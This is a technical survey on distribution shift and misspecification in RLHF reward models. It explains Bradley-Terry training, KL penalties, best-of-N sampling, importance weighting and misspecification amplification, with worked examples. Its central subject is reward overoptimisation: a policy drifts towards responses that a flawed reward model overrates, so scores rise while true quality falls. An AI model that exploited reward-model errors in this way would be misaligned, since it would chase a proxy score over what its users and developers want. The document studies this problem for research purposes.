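# Distribution shift and model misspecification in reward models

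## Reward models, distribution shift and misspecification

A reward model is a machine learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers of language models train it on comparisons, in which a person or another AI system picks the better of two responses, and then use its scores to train the language model itself. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as now one part of a longer process that also includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. No program can check tone or helpfulness, so training for these qualities still relies heavily on learned scores. *Open Rubric System* (2026), which proposes an alternative,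 calls models that output a single score "the standard reward interface" in RLHF.

A reward model's score stands in for human judgement, and developers fit the model to a limited set of responses. Training then leads the language model to produce different kinds of responses, for which the scores are less reliable. Researchers agree that this happens but disagree about why, and their explanations imply different remedies.

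### From comparisons to scores

Much of the standard method for training reward models comes from work on summarisation. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) first fine-tuned a language model on summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts. They then collected pairs of summaries of the same post, some written by their models and some by people, and hired labellers to choose the better summary in each pair. They released a data set of 64,832 comparisons. For the reward model, they took the fine-tuned language model and added an output layer that returns one number.

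Labellers give choices, not numbers, so some assumption has to connect the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and two responses a and b, it sets

P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score, and the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can only determine differences between scores (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

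Training minimises the average, over all comparisons, of the loss

−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

The loss on a comparison is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, and about 2.13 if it scores the loser 2 points above the winner. Minimising the average loss is the same as choosing the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. Liu and colleagues note that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, this reduces to logistic regression on differences between features. This is one reason to expect classical regression theory to be useful for understanding reward models, although in practice developers usually train the entire network rather than only the weights on fixed features.

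### Optimising against the score

The language model that produces the responses is called the policy. In reinforcement learning the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score, so that the policy maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β × (KL divergence of the policy from its starting point).

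The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty on that distance. The method's designers added the penalty partly to keep the policy's outputs from differing too much from those in the reward model's training data, so they already expected problems with outputs further from that data.

Best-of-N, a simpler method, draws N responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's parameters don't change, but the responses that reach the user follow a new distribution. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compute the KL divergence of this new distribution from the original as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. The divergence grows slowly with N because best-of-N can only select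 among responses the original policy would have produced anyway.

With either method, developers fit the reward model on one distribution of responses and apply it to another. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025), all the comparisons come from the starting policy, so the mismatch begins with the first policy update. Other pipelines add responses from other sources or collect new comparisons during training, which reduces the mismatch but doesn't eliminate it.

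The direction of the change matters as much as its size. Optimisation moves the policy towards high scores, and a score can be high because the response is good or because the reward model overrates it. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the policy will then keep lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps. They report seeing very long answers from optimised policies in other experiments. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen an extreme case, in which scores became negatively correlated with labellers' preferences.

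### A change in the inputs or a change in the labels

Under covariate shift, the inputs to a model (its covariates) follow one distribution in training and another in use, while the relation between input and label stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons, where the same labels still apply. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) distinguishes covariate shift from label shift, where the frequencies of the labels change, and from concept shift, where the correct label for the same input changes.

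For a reward model the input is a prompt with two responses, and the label is the labeller's choice. If the policy changes but the same labellers would still judge any given pair as they did before, the shift is a covariate shift. Now suppose that the developer rewrites the labelling guide to favour brief answers. A pair that the long answer used to win now goes to the short one, and the old comparisons are evidence about a standard nobody uses any more. That is concept shift, and a better fit to the old comparisons does nothing to repair it. (Label shift hardly arises here, since showing the two responses in random order makes each position win half the time.)

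Ackermann and colleagues calculate how much more probable a labelled comparison is under a later policy than under the starting one by dividing the first probability by the second. Because they assume fixed labelling, the labellers' probability of choosing as they did is the same in both and cancels. This leaves only the policies' own probabilities, which developers can compute.

Labellers' mistakes do not break the assumption that the relation between input and label is stable, provided the mistakes are consistent. If labellers are fooled by confident but false answers at a constant rate, that relation does not change, but the labels fail to reflect what people wanted. Gao and colleagues rightly treat this mismatch between labels and human intent as a separate source of overoptimisation, because it would remain even if the reward model fit the labels perfectly.

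### Model classes and what a fit converges to

The remaining terms are easiest to define on a toy problem. Suppose a reward model's only input is the length of an answer, x, measured in hundreds of words. True quality is 4x − x², which rises up to 200 words and then falls, reaching zero at 400. To keep the arithmetic simple, labellers report quality directly as a number and training minimises squared error.

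A model class is the set of all functions that a model can express by changing its parameters. If the reward model computes a + bx, its class is the set of straight lines. If the true function is 4x − x², no straight line equals it, so the class is misspecified. Adding an x² term gives the class of quadratic curves, which contains the true function, so it is well-specified. Both terms describe only the class, so a model from a well-specified class can still predict badly if there are too few examples to find the right parameters.

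With unlimited data, the fit converges to the projection of the true function, which is the member of the class closest to it on average under the training distribution. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) defines closeness as the average squared difference. If training answers are spread evenly between 0 and 200 words, the best line is 2/3 + 2x, where x is length in hundreds of words, so predicted quality rises with length. At 400 words that line predicts a quality of 8.7, but the true quality is 0. If training answers are spread evenly between 200 and 400 words, the best line is 26/3 − 2x, and predicted quality falls with length. The slope changes sign only because the training distribution changed, since the class and the true function are the same in both cases. The quadratic class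 recovers the true curve from either set of answers, which illustrates the classical result on covariate shift.

The straight line's error is approximation error, which remains even with unlimited data because the model class does not contain the true function. Estimation error comes from having finitely many examples.

The density ratio is how many times more probable an input is in use than in training. If a certain kind of answer makes up 1% of the training data and 20% of what the optimised policy writes, its ratio is 20. The ratio for a pair of responses is the product of their individual ratios, so if each response has become ten times as probable, the pair's ratio is 100. Importance weighting multiplies each training example's loss by its density ratio, so that the fit suits the distribution in use. It would fail in the toy problem if no training answer exceeded 200 words, because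 there would be no 400-word examples to weight. Language models give every possible response some positive probability, as Ackermann and colleagues observe, so the ratio always exists in theory, but a finite data set may still contain no example of the responses that matter. How well the training data represent the inputs that matter in use is usually called coverage.

### The gold reward model

Studying overoptimisation with human labellers is expensive, since each point on a curve takes many new judgements. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the labellers with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, and treated its score as the true quality of a response. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train "proxy"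 reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-N, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

Many later experiments use the same design. Gold labels come from a single score, so they always fit a single ranking of responses, while human choices may not. The design can help separate the effect of a small reward model from the effect of too little data, but it is of little use for studying harm that comes from reducing human preferences to one number.

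### Where the harm might come from

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons why their reward model's scores went wrong as the policy drifted. The model had "limited capacity", and it had learned from a small number of comparisons drawn from a narrow range of summaries. These explanations have since developed into separate views, and a third has been proposed.

Ackermann and colleagues assume that the true human reward generally lies outside the class of functions the reward model can express, and they interpret overoptimisation as covariate shift under this misspecification. On this view, the reward model is like the straight line fitted to short answers. It is the best fit in its class for the starting policy but not for later policies, and collecting more comparisons from the starting policy doesn't change that. Larger reward models can express more functions, so they should be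 less affected.

Another view is that the main problem is missing data. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) argue that modern models are expressive enough to make many problems "approximately" well-specified. If that holds for reward models, most of the harm must come from estimation error, which covariate shift can make much worse. In their bound, the error on new inputs is inversely proportional to the number of training examples, but it grows when the training inputs carry little information about the parameters that matter for the new ones. The natural remedy is to collect comparisons on the kinds of outputs the policy is moving toward, which a larger network can't replace.

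The remaining view is that the model of human preference is itself wrong. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out when a score can reproduce a set of preferences through the Bradley-Terry formula, and often none can. If most labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores will match their choices. Training then converges to a projection that depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. Changing the policy changes those frequencies, so the shift does harm even when the network can express every possible score.

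## The classical result and why it holds

The explanation based on the limits of the reward model's class has the strongest theoretical support. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied how to fit a model when inputs are distributed differently in the sample than in the population, as in many surveys. If the model is misspecified and the sample is large, the best approach is to weight each observation by its density ratio. If the model is well-specified, the ordinary unweighted fit is best despite the change in inputs.

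The classical result extended earlier work on misspecified models. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable, and its long-standing guarantees assumed that the true distribution lay inside the model class. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) showed that when this assumption fails, the estimate still converges, and its limit is the member of the class with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. White credits Berk and Huber with considering the problem earlier.

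Standard regression theory treats the inputs as fixed. This is justified if the model is correct, because the distribution of the inputs then carries no information about the parameters. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) calls the practice "perilous under misspecification".

### The proof

The argument starts with a single input. Write p*(y|x) for the true probability of label y at input x, and p_θ(y|x) for the model's probability, where θ stands for the parameters. The expected log loss at x has two parts:

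E[−log p_θ(y|x)] = E[−log p*(y|x)] + KL(p*(·|x) ‖ p_θ(·|x)).

The first part comes from the randomness of the labels, which no model can remove. The second is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, which is zero if they agree and positive otherwise. The true conditional distribution therefore minimises the expected loss at every input. Suppose labellers prefer response a to response b 73% of the time. A reward model that predicts 73% has an expected loss of 0.583 on this pair. Predicting 50% raises the loss to 0.693, and predicting 90% raises it to 0.699.

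Training minimises an average of these losses, weighted by each input's probability. Suppose some parameter setting θ₀ gives the true distribution at every input. Then θ₀ has the lowest possible loss at each input, so it minimises the average under any weights, including those in training and those in use. *Lecture 3* (Feng and Tian, 2024), part of a short course on transfer learning, gives the argument in this form. *Models as Approximations II* (Buja and colleagues, 2016) states the result as a lemma that covers log loss and a wider family of losses.

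If the model class does not contain the true distribution, usually no parameter setting is best at every input. Fitting then trades accuracy at some inputs for accuracy at others, with more weight on inputs that are common in training. The minimiser, called the projection, is the member of the class with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, averaged over the training inputs. Changing the input distribution changes these weights and so, in general, the projection.

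*Models as Approximations I* (Buja et al., 2014) shows that the best straight-line fit under squared error depends on the input distribution if and only if the true function is nonlinear. Two studies can therefore fit the same model to the same variables and get different coefficients, without a mistake in either, because their inputs were distributed differently. Similarly, two developers could train identical networks on unlimited labels from the same people and get reward models that disagree, because they collected responses from different policies.

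For reward models, assuming that the model class contains the truth means assuming both that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula for some score and that the network can express that score. A larger network helps only with the second assumption.

### An example with three inputs

Suppose the only possible inputs are 0, 1 and 2, and the true function is x². Most training inputs are 0 or 1, but most inputs in use are 1 or 2, as if a policy had moved towards the responses with the highest scores. The model class contains only straight lines, and the fit minimises squared error with unlimited data.

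| Input | Truth | Probability in training | Probability in use | Best line for training | Best line for use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.10 | −0.21 | −0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 3.05 | 3.79 |

The line that best fits the training distribution is −0.21 + 1.63x, with an average squared error of 0.189. On the distribution in use, the same line has an error of 0.488. All of the increase comes from input 2, where the prediction is too low by 0.95. This error adds 0.09 to the average when input 2 makes up 10% of the data, and 0.40 when it makes up 45%.

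The line −0.95 + 2.37x does much better in use, where its error is 0.189, the same as the fitted line's error in training. More training examples would not lead the fit to this line, because the fit has already converged. Held-out examples from the training distribution would not reveal the problem either, because the fitted line's error on them is still 0.189.

If the class contains all quadratic curves, the fit recovers x² from the training distribution and has zero error on both distributions, even though the shift is the same as before. This example is the simplest form of the argument for larger reward models.

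In this example the fitted line underrates the inputs that become common, whereas the toy reward model in the previous section, a line fitted to short answers, overrated long ones. The theorem allows errors in either direction, so it can't by itself explain why reward model scores tend to be too high after optimisation. The explanation also depends on the fact that optimisation pushes the policy towards high scores, including mistaken ones.

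### Importance weighting and its price

If the class can't be enlarged, a change in the weights can still move the fit to the right projection. Let p(x) be the probability of an input in training and q(x) its probability in use. For any loss ℓ,

Σ q(x) ℓ(x, θ) = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · ℓ(x, θ).

The left side is the average loss in use. The right side is an average over training inputs, with each loss multiplied by the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x). So a developer who has n training examples can minimise

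(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ, θ),

and with enough data the result approaches the best member of the class for the distribution in use. In the example the weights are 0.22, 1 and 4.5. The weighted fit converges to −0.95 + 2.37x, and the error in use falls from 0.488 to 0.189. It falls no further, because weighting finds the best line and the truth is not a line.

Weighting increases the variance of the fit. A training example at input 2 now counts about twenty times as much as one at input 0, so the fit depends heavily on the tenth of the data at input 2 and on the noise in those labels. To isolate this effect, suppose that the true function were a line and that each label had noise with variance σ². The table compares three ways of weighting, the middle of which uses the square root of the density ratio.

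| Weights | Error in use with unlimited data, if the truth is x² | Estimation error in use with n examples, if the truth is a line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.488 | 3.15 σ²/n |
| Square root of the density ratio | 0.252 | 3.65 σ²/n |
| Density ratio | 0.189 | 4.72 σ²/n |

Full weighting raises the estimation error by half and has no benefit when the class is well-specified. When the class is misspecified, weighting removes an error that more data would not reduce, and the variance it adds shrinks as n grows. Shimodaira found that intermediate weighting works best for samples of moderate size, and chose the weights with a criterion that estimates the expected loss. Another compromise is to cap the weights at a threshold. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin et al., 2023) shows that the cap introduces some bias but can speed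 up convergence if the developer raises it at a suitable rate as the data grow.

Testing each weighting strength on held-out training data, the usual way to choose one, can choose poorly because that data doesn't reflect the shift in inputs. In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) fitted lines to a curve using 150 training inputs centred on 1, with test inputs centred on 2. They raised the density ratio to a power between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting) and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. When they chose the power by ordinary cross-validation, the average test error was 0.356. When they also weighted the held-out errors by the density ratio, the average fell to 0.077, close to the 0.069 possible with the best choice in each run. A developer who compares reward models on held-out comparisons from the old policy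 faces the same problem.

Comparing weighted and unweighted fits can also test for misspecification. If the model class contains the true function and the data are plentiful, the two fits should agree, so a large gap between them is evidence of misspecification. Agreement is weaker evidence that the class is well-specified, because the fits can also agree under some misspecified classes.

### Three parts of the error

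The example makes it possible to separate errors that call for different remedies. Let E(f) be the average squared difference between a function f and the truth under the distribution in use. Write f_use for the best member of the class there, f_train for the projection under the training distribution, and f̂ for the function actually fitted to n examples. Then

E(f̂) = E(f_use) + [E(f_train) − E(f_use)] + [E(f̂) − E(f_train)].

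E(f_use) is the lowest error the class can achieve in use, which is 0.189 for the line. The first bracket is the extra error from fitting the wrong distribution, which is 0.488 − 0.189 = 0.299. The last bracket is estimation error, which goes to zero as n grows. If the class is well-specified and the training data identify the function, f_use and f_train are both the true function, so E(f_use) and the first bracket are zero and only estimation error is left.

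This is a precise version of the misspecification view, in which the harm from shift is the 0.299 and possibly also a rise in the class's best error. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove a similar separation for kernel ridge regression, a family of methods that includes straight lines, polynomials and some idealised neural networks. They bound the distance between the fitted function and the best member of the class in use by an estimation term plus the distance between the two projections. Without the right weights, more data does not reduce the distance between the projections. They also show that the shift affects the estimation term, so it can increase the error of even a well-specified model when data are limited.

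A richer class can reduce every part of the error except estimation error, which it may well increase. Weighting reduces the 0.299 but does not change the lowest error the class can reach. New comparisons from the current policy remove the 0.299 by matching the training distribution to the one in use, and they also reduce estimation error. If they improve a reward model, the original problem could therefore have been either misspecification or missing data. Weighting the old comparisons distinguishes these explanations better because it adds no new labels.

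### What the word "only" assumes

In *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) state the classical result bluntly, writing that covariate shift matters in fitting parameters "only when the model used for function learning is misspecified". They also report the objection that importance weighting is unnecessary because a sufficiently complex model solves the problem. They reply that overly complex models have huge variance, so in practice one needs a model of intermediate complexity and a way to choose it that the shift hasn't biased. The three-input example supports their reply. With noisy labels, the quadratic's estimation error in use is 5.72 σ²/n, while a line's would be 3.15 σ²/n if the truth were a line. In the 2009 collection *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues list whether "sufficiently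 rich models" escape the effects of shift as a recurrent question in the field.

The claim that covariate shift harms only misspecified models depends on four assumptions: the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same (as the definition of covariate shift requires), the training data are unlimited, the training inputs are enough to identify the function everywhere it will be used, and "harm" means bias that more data can't remove.

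The theorem assumes unlimited data, so "harm" here means only error that remains as the number of examples grows without limit. In the example, a well-specified line fitted to n examples from the distribution in use would have an estimation error of 2σ²/n on that distribution. Fitted to n examples from the training distribution instead, it has an error of 3.15σ²/n. The shift therefore increases the error by more than half, even though the model is well specified. This isn't harm in the theorem's sense because the error vanishes in the limit, but a developer with a fixed budget for labels might consider it harmful.

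The theorem also assumes that training minimizes the average loss, but many developers add a penalty on large parameters. Buja and colleagues show that in linear regression, a fixed penalty generally makes the solution depend on the input distribution even when the truth is linear, so the fit misses the right function even though the class contains it. Stopping training early can have a similar effect. The penalty's effect disappears if the penalty shrinks toward zero as the data grow, as the theory usually assumes.

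Identification is the most demanding condition for reward models. Suppose that input 2 never appears in training and the model class is the quadratics. Every curve of the form cx² + (1 − c)x passes through the true values at 0 and 1, but its prediction at 2 is 2 + 2c, which can be any number. The fit may therefore be very wrong at 2, even though the class is well-specified and the data at 0 and 1 are unlimited. As with the missing 400-word answers in the previous section, weighting can't help. Feng and Tian accordingly list two conditions for avoiding the effects of the shift, a well-specified model and enough "curvature" in the training loss, meaning that the loss must rise clearly as the parameters move away from the true ones.

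Suppose a reward model can give any score to any response, and labellers compare A with B and C with D but never compare a response from one pair with a response from the other. No number of these comparisons determines whether A is better than C.

Enlarging the class therefore helps meet one condition but makes another harder to meet. Data at two inputs determine a straight line, but a quadratic needs three. A class containing every possible function would never be misspecified, but data at some inputs would determine nothing about the function's values at others. Real networks fall between these extremes. Training usually favours some of the functions that fit the data over others, but the classical theorem doesn't guarantee which ones. The theorem therefore supports using larger reward models only where the training responses already cover what the policy will write.

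Shimodaira's setting also differs from RLHF in that the distribution in use does not depend on the fitted model. The proof still applies because it holds for every input distribution, including one that an optimiser produces by searching for high scores. If data are unlimited and the training inputs identify the function everywhere, the reward model has no errors for the policy to exploit. With limited data, the policy tends to move towards responses that the reward model scores too highly, so the average estimation error over a distribution chosen in advance can understate the harm.

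### Why misspecification alone is not enough

In the classical result, misspecification is necessary for lasting bias, but not every shift does damage when the class is misspecified. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi, 2024) says only that the best parameters for training and for use may differ if the class lacks the true function. Suppose that quality depends only on an answer's length, in a way the reward model can't fully express. If the policy moves from cookery to chemistry while the lengths of its answers keep the same distribution, the best fit in length and its average error stay the same.

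This is compatible with the "if and only if" result that Buja and colleagues prove for straight lines. If the true function is nonlinear, some shifts in the input distribution change the best-fitting line, but others do not.

Error can still rise when the projection stays the same. Suppose the truth is again x², and a line is fitted to training inputs that are 1 or 3 with equal probability. The best line is 4x − 3, which passes through both true values and has zero error. Now suppose the inputs in use are 0, 2 and 4, with probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8. The best line is still 4x − 3, but its average squared error is 3. Fitting to the wrong distribution added none of this error, so weighting would not reduce it. The error rose because the lowest error any line can achieve is higher on the new inputs.

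In this example the problem can't be detected from the training data, because a line fits them perfectly. Buja and colleagues point out that misspecification depends on the range of the inputs, because simple functions approximate complicated ones better over a narrow range. A reward model may therefore look well-specified on one policy's responses and be badly misspecified on its successor's. To be well-specified on both, the model class must contain a single function that matches the true one on both sets of responses. Buja and colleagues regard a match on even one set as an ideal, writing that well-specification "is never a fact" and that in practice there are only degrees of misspecification.

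## The case that large models are nearly well-specified, and how near is near enough

If no real model class contains the truth exactly, we need to know what happens when a class comes close. Large neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, and larger ones can usually approximate them more closely. Ge and colleagues use this to justify studying well-specified models. Gogolashvili and colleagues use it to explain why larger models often perform better under covariate shift, since extra parameters move a misspecified problem closer to a well-specified one. On this argument, a big enough reward model would behave almost as if its class contained people's true preferences, and the harm from shift would fade.

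Larger model classes probably come closer to the truth, but even a small remaining gap may do significant harm, depending on how far the policy has moved.

### What more parameters do in theory

*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) gives the most direct theoretical support. It analyzes a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. The inputs are Gaussian, the true function is linear and the labels are noisy. Covariate shift here changes how much the inputs vary in each direction. The results are exact in the limit where the numbers of examples, input dimensions and hidden units all grow in proportion.

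They first treat ordinary linear regression, which makes it easy to see what a hard shift is. With m examples, d input dimensions and label noise of variance σ², the expected error in use is

σ² · d/(m − d − 1) · average of (rᵢ/λᵢ),

where λᵢ is the variance of the inputs along direction i in training and rᵢ is their variance along that direction in use. If inputs vary four times as much along some direction in use, that direction contributes four times as much error. The hardest shifts move variation into directions that hardly varied in training, where the data say least about the coefficients. The linear model here is well-specified, so all of this is estimation error.

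Tripuraneni and colleagues split the network's error into bias, the error of the average prediction over random training sets and random weights, and variance around that average. If the inputs have the same overall scale in training and use, adding hidden units never raises the bias. If training also uses no penalty and the network already has more hidden units than examples, adding more never raises the variance or widens the gap between the error under a hard shift and the error without a shift. With fewer hidden units than examples, a larger network can be worse, because the variance rises sharply as the number of hidden units approaches the number of examples.

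In this theory, adding parameters narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Even with infinitely many hidden units and the best possible penalty, the error is higher under harder shifts. This error approaches zero only as the number of examples becomes large relative to the number of input dimensions. If a developer tunes the penalty on unshifted data, a larger model may also do worse than a smaller one under a hard shift, over some range of sizes.

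The theory also leaves out the kind of misspecification that matters most for reward models. In this high-dimensional limit, a model can learn only linear functions, so the theory doesn't cover the toy problem in which quality rises with length and then falls. In that problem, the policy drifts toward lengths where quality declines, and the training data hardly showed that decline.

Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, found a limit to the benefit even for linear models. They study regression with more input dimensions than examples, where many sets of coefficients fit the training labels perfectly and the method takes the set with the smallest norm. The inputs vary a great deal along k "signal" directions and very little along a large number of "noise" directions. A shift multiplies the inputs' variance by α along the signal directions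 and by β along the noise directions. Up to constants, and in units of the label noise, the variance part of the error in use is then

α · k/n + β · n/R,

where n is the number of examples and R is the effective number of noise directions. Overparameterisation here means a large R.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 50 signal directions and an R of 10,000, and the shift quadruples the variance along every direction. The signal term is then 0.2 and the noise term 0.4, for a total error of 0.6, compared with 0.15 without the shift. Raising R tenfold cuts the noise term to 0.04 but leaves the signal term unchanged. Mallinar and colleagues conclude that robustness to shifts in the signal directions does not depend on the degree of overparameterisation. Only more examples reduce the signal term. This could matter a lot for reward models, since optimisation plausibly pushes a policy along features,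 such as length or level of detail, that vary widely in the training data and account for much of the score.

Mallinar and colleagues also trained three-layer networks on synthetic data and found that the width of the hidden layers made no difference to their results. The results depended instead on whether the inputs had more dimensions than there were examples. In linear regression the number of parameters equals the number of input dimensions, so their effects can't be separated, but a developer who enlarges a reward model adds parameters without changing its inputs. The finding is still consistent with the random-feature theory, which shows only that extra width doesn't widen the gap.

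### Flexible models can be misspecified too

In both of these theories the true function is linear, so much of the harm they describe is estimation error. Gogolashvili and colleagues study flexible models whose function class does not contain the true function. They analyze kernel ridge regression, which predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples, as measured by a kernel function, and penalizes complicated functions. With common kernels the function class has infinitely many dimensions, but it can still be misspecified, for instance if it contains only smooth functions and the true function has a jump.

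Flexibility alone does not remove the problem. If such a class has a member closest to the truth but does not contain the truth itself, the fit still converges to the projection under the training distribution, as the straight line did in the earlier examples.

In their simulations, whether weighting helped depended on how badly the model was misspecified. They fitted a Gaussian kernel, whose functions are all very smooth, to training inputs centred on 0 and tested it on inputs centred on 1.5. When the true function was a gentle dip around 0, the unweighted fit did slightly better than the weighted one. When the function was almost a step, weighting helped. The kernel's function class contains neither function, but it can approximate the dip far more easily. When they replaced the Gaussian kernel with straight lines, weighting clearly helped on the gentle dip as well.

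Universal kernels, such as the Gaussian, are an important exception because their functions can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a bounded range. Gogolashvili and colleagues note that the projection under a universal kernel is the truth itself, whatever the input distribution. The harm in the near-step simulation therefore comes from limited data and would disappear with enough examples and a shrinking penalty. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (Liu and Guo, 2025) derives convergence rates for a family of weighted methods that includes kernel ridge regression and gradient descent with early stopping. If the truth lies outside the class but isn't too irregular, the fit still converges to it, at a rate that depends on how irregular the truth is and how large the density ratios get.

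A model class can be misspecified in two ways. Some classes don't contain the true function but do contain functions arbitrarily close to it, and for them misspecification only slows learning. A network of fixed size generally can't get closer to the true function than some minimum distance. The scale argument is that, for a large enough network, this distance is too small to matter.

### How a small error grows under shift

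Amortila and colleagues tested that claim under favourable conditions. They assume the class contains a function f̄ within ε of the truth at every input, even those rare in training. Let C be the largest density ratio, so no input is more than C times as probable in use as in training.

The squared error of f̄ is at most ε² on any distribution. With unlimited data, ordinary training selects the function with the lowest average squared error in training, so that function's training error is also at most ε². No input is more than C times as likely in use as in training, so the function's error in use is at most Cε².

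That allows an error far above ε², and Amortila and colleagues show that a fit can come arbitrarily close to the limit. In their construction, the true value is 0.5 everywhere. Training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and inputs in use between 0 and 1/C. The class has only two members. One is f̄, which is too high by ε everywhere. The other is right except between 0 and 1/C, where it is too high by slightly less than √C · ε. With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, the second function's error there is slightly less than 0.5, and the table uses 0.49.

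| | f̄, slightly wrong everywhere | The other function, badly wrong on rare inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction on the common 99% of training inputs | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Prediction on the rare 1% | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Average squared error in training | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |
| Average squared error in use | 0.0025 | 0.2401 |

Training selects the function that is badly wrong on rare inputs because its average error is slightly lower than that of f̄. In use, every input is one of those rare ones. As the selected function's overestimate approaches 0.5, its squared error in use approaches 0.25, which is 100 times the 0.0025 that f̄ would have had. More data can't change which function is selected. Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification.

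In the reward-model case, the selected function scores 99% of responses perfectly and greatly overrates the other 1%. Amortila and colleagues let an adversary choose the distribution in use, but no adversary is needed here, because an optimiser would favour the overrated responses, which have the highest scores. If a developer applies best-of-100 to this reward model, at least one of the 100 draws falls in the overrated 1% in 63% of cases, so the average squared error is 0.15, about 60 times that of f̄.

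A reward model that is 0.05 too high everywhere would be perfect on comparisons, so that detail of the example doesn't carry over. The problem returns if f̄ is instead 0.05 too high on a random half of responses and 0.05 too low on the rest. On random pairs of equally good responses, its expected log loss then exceeds the minimum by 0.00062. The loss of the second function, which overrates 1% of responses by 0.49, exceeds the minimum by 0.00059, so training on comparisons would still select the second function.

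This is a worst case, built from a class of two functions chosen to make training fail. Natural classes may amplify error much less. In the previous section's example with three inputs, the largest density ratio is 4.5, and the line −0.5 + 2x differs from x² by 0.5 at every input, so its squared error is 0.25 on any distribution. Under the bound, the fitted line's error in use could be as high as 4.5 × 0.25 = 1.125, but it is actually 0.488, about twice the error of −0.5 + 2x. Amortila and colleagues leave open how common and how serious amplification is in practice.

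Even so, the bound quantifies how near is near enough. To guarantee a squared error below a tolerance δ after a shift, ε must be at most √(δ/C). If a larger network halves ε, the bound on the error falls to a quarter, but it returns to its original value if further optimisation makes C four times as large.

### How large the density ratio gets

If the training responses came from the same policy, the density ratio for best-of-N is at most N. Best-of-N can return a response only if it appears among the N draws, and the probability of that is at most N times its probability in a single draw. A rare response that outscores all others nearly reaches this limit. If its original probability was one in a million, best-of-1,000 returns it almost once in a thousand attempts. For a pair of independently selected responses, the limit is N².

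Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit. If training fully maximises the score minus β times the KL divergence, the resulting policy is

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π₀ is the starting policy and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The density ratio of a response is exp(r(y)/β)/Z, which is at most exp((r(y) − average score)/β), with the average taken over the starting policy. For a response that scores 3 points above average, this is about 20 if β = 1 and about 3.3 million if β = 0.2. Without any penalty, the policy eventually gives only the highest-scoring response. The ratio is then one divided by that response's original probability, which can be astronomically small for a long text.

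The KL divergence also gives a lower limit on C. The divergence is the average log density ratio over the optimised policy's responses, so at a divergence of K nats, some response must have a ratio of at least e^K. The table shows how close the class must be to the truth, at every input, for the bound to guarantee an average squared error of at most 0.0025 in use.

| KL divergence (nats) | Largest density ratio is at least | ε must be at most |
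|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.0041 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.00034 |
| 20 | 490 million | 0.0000023 |

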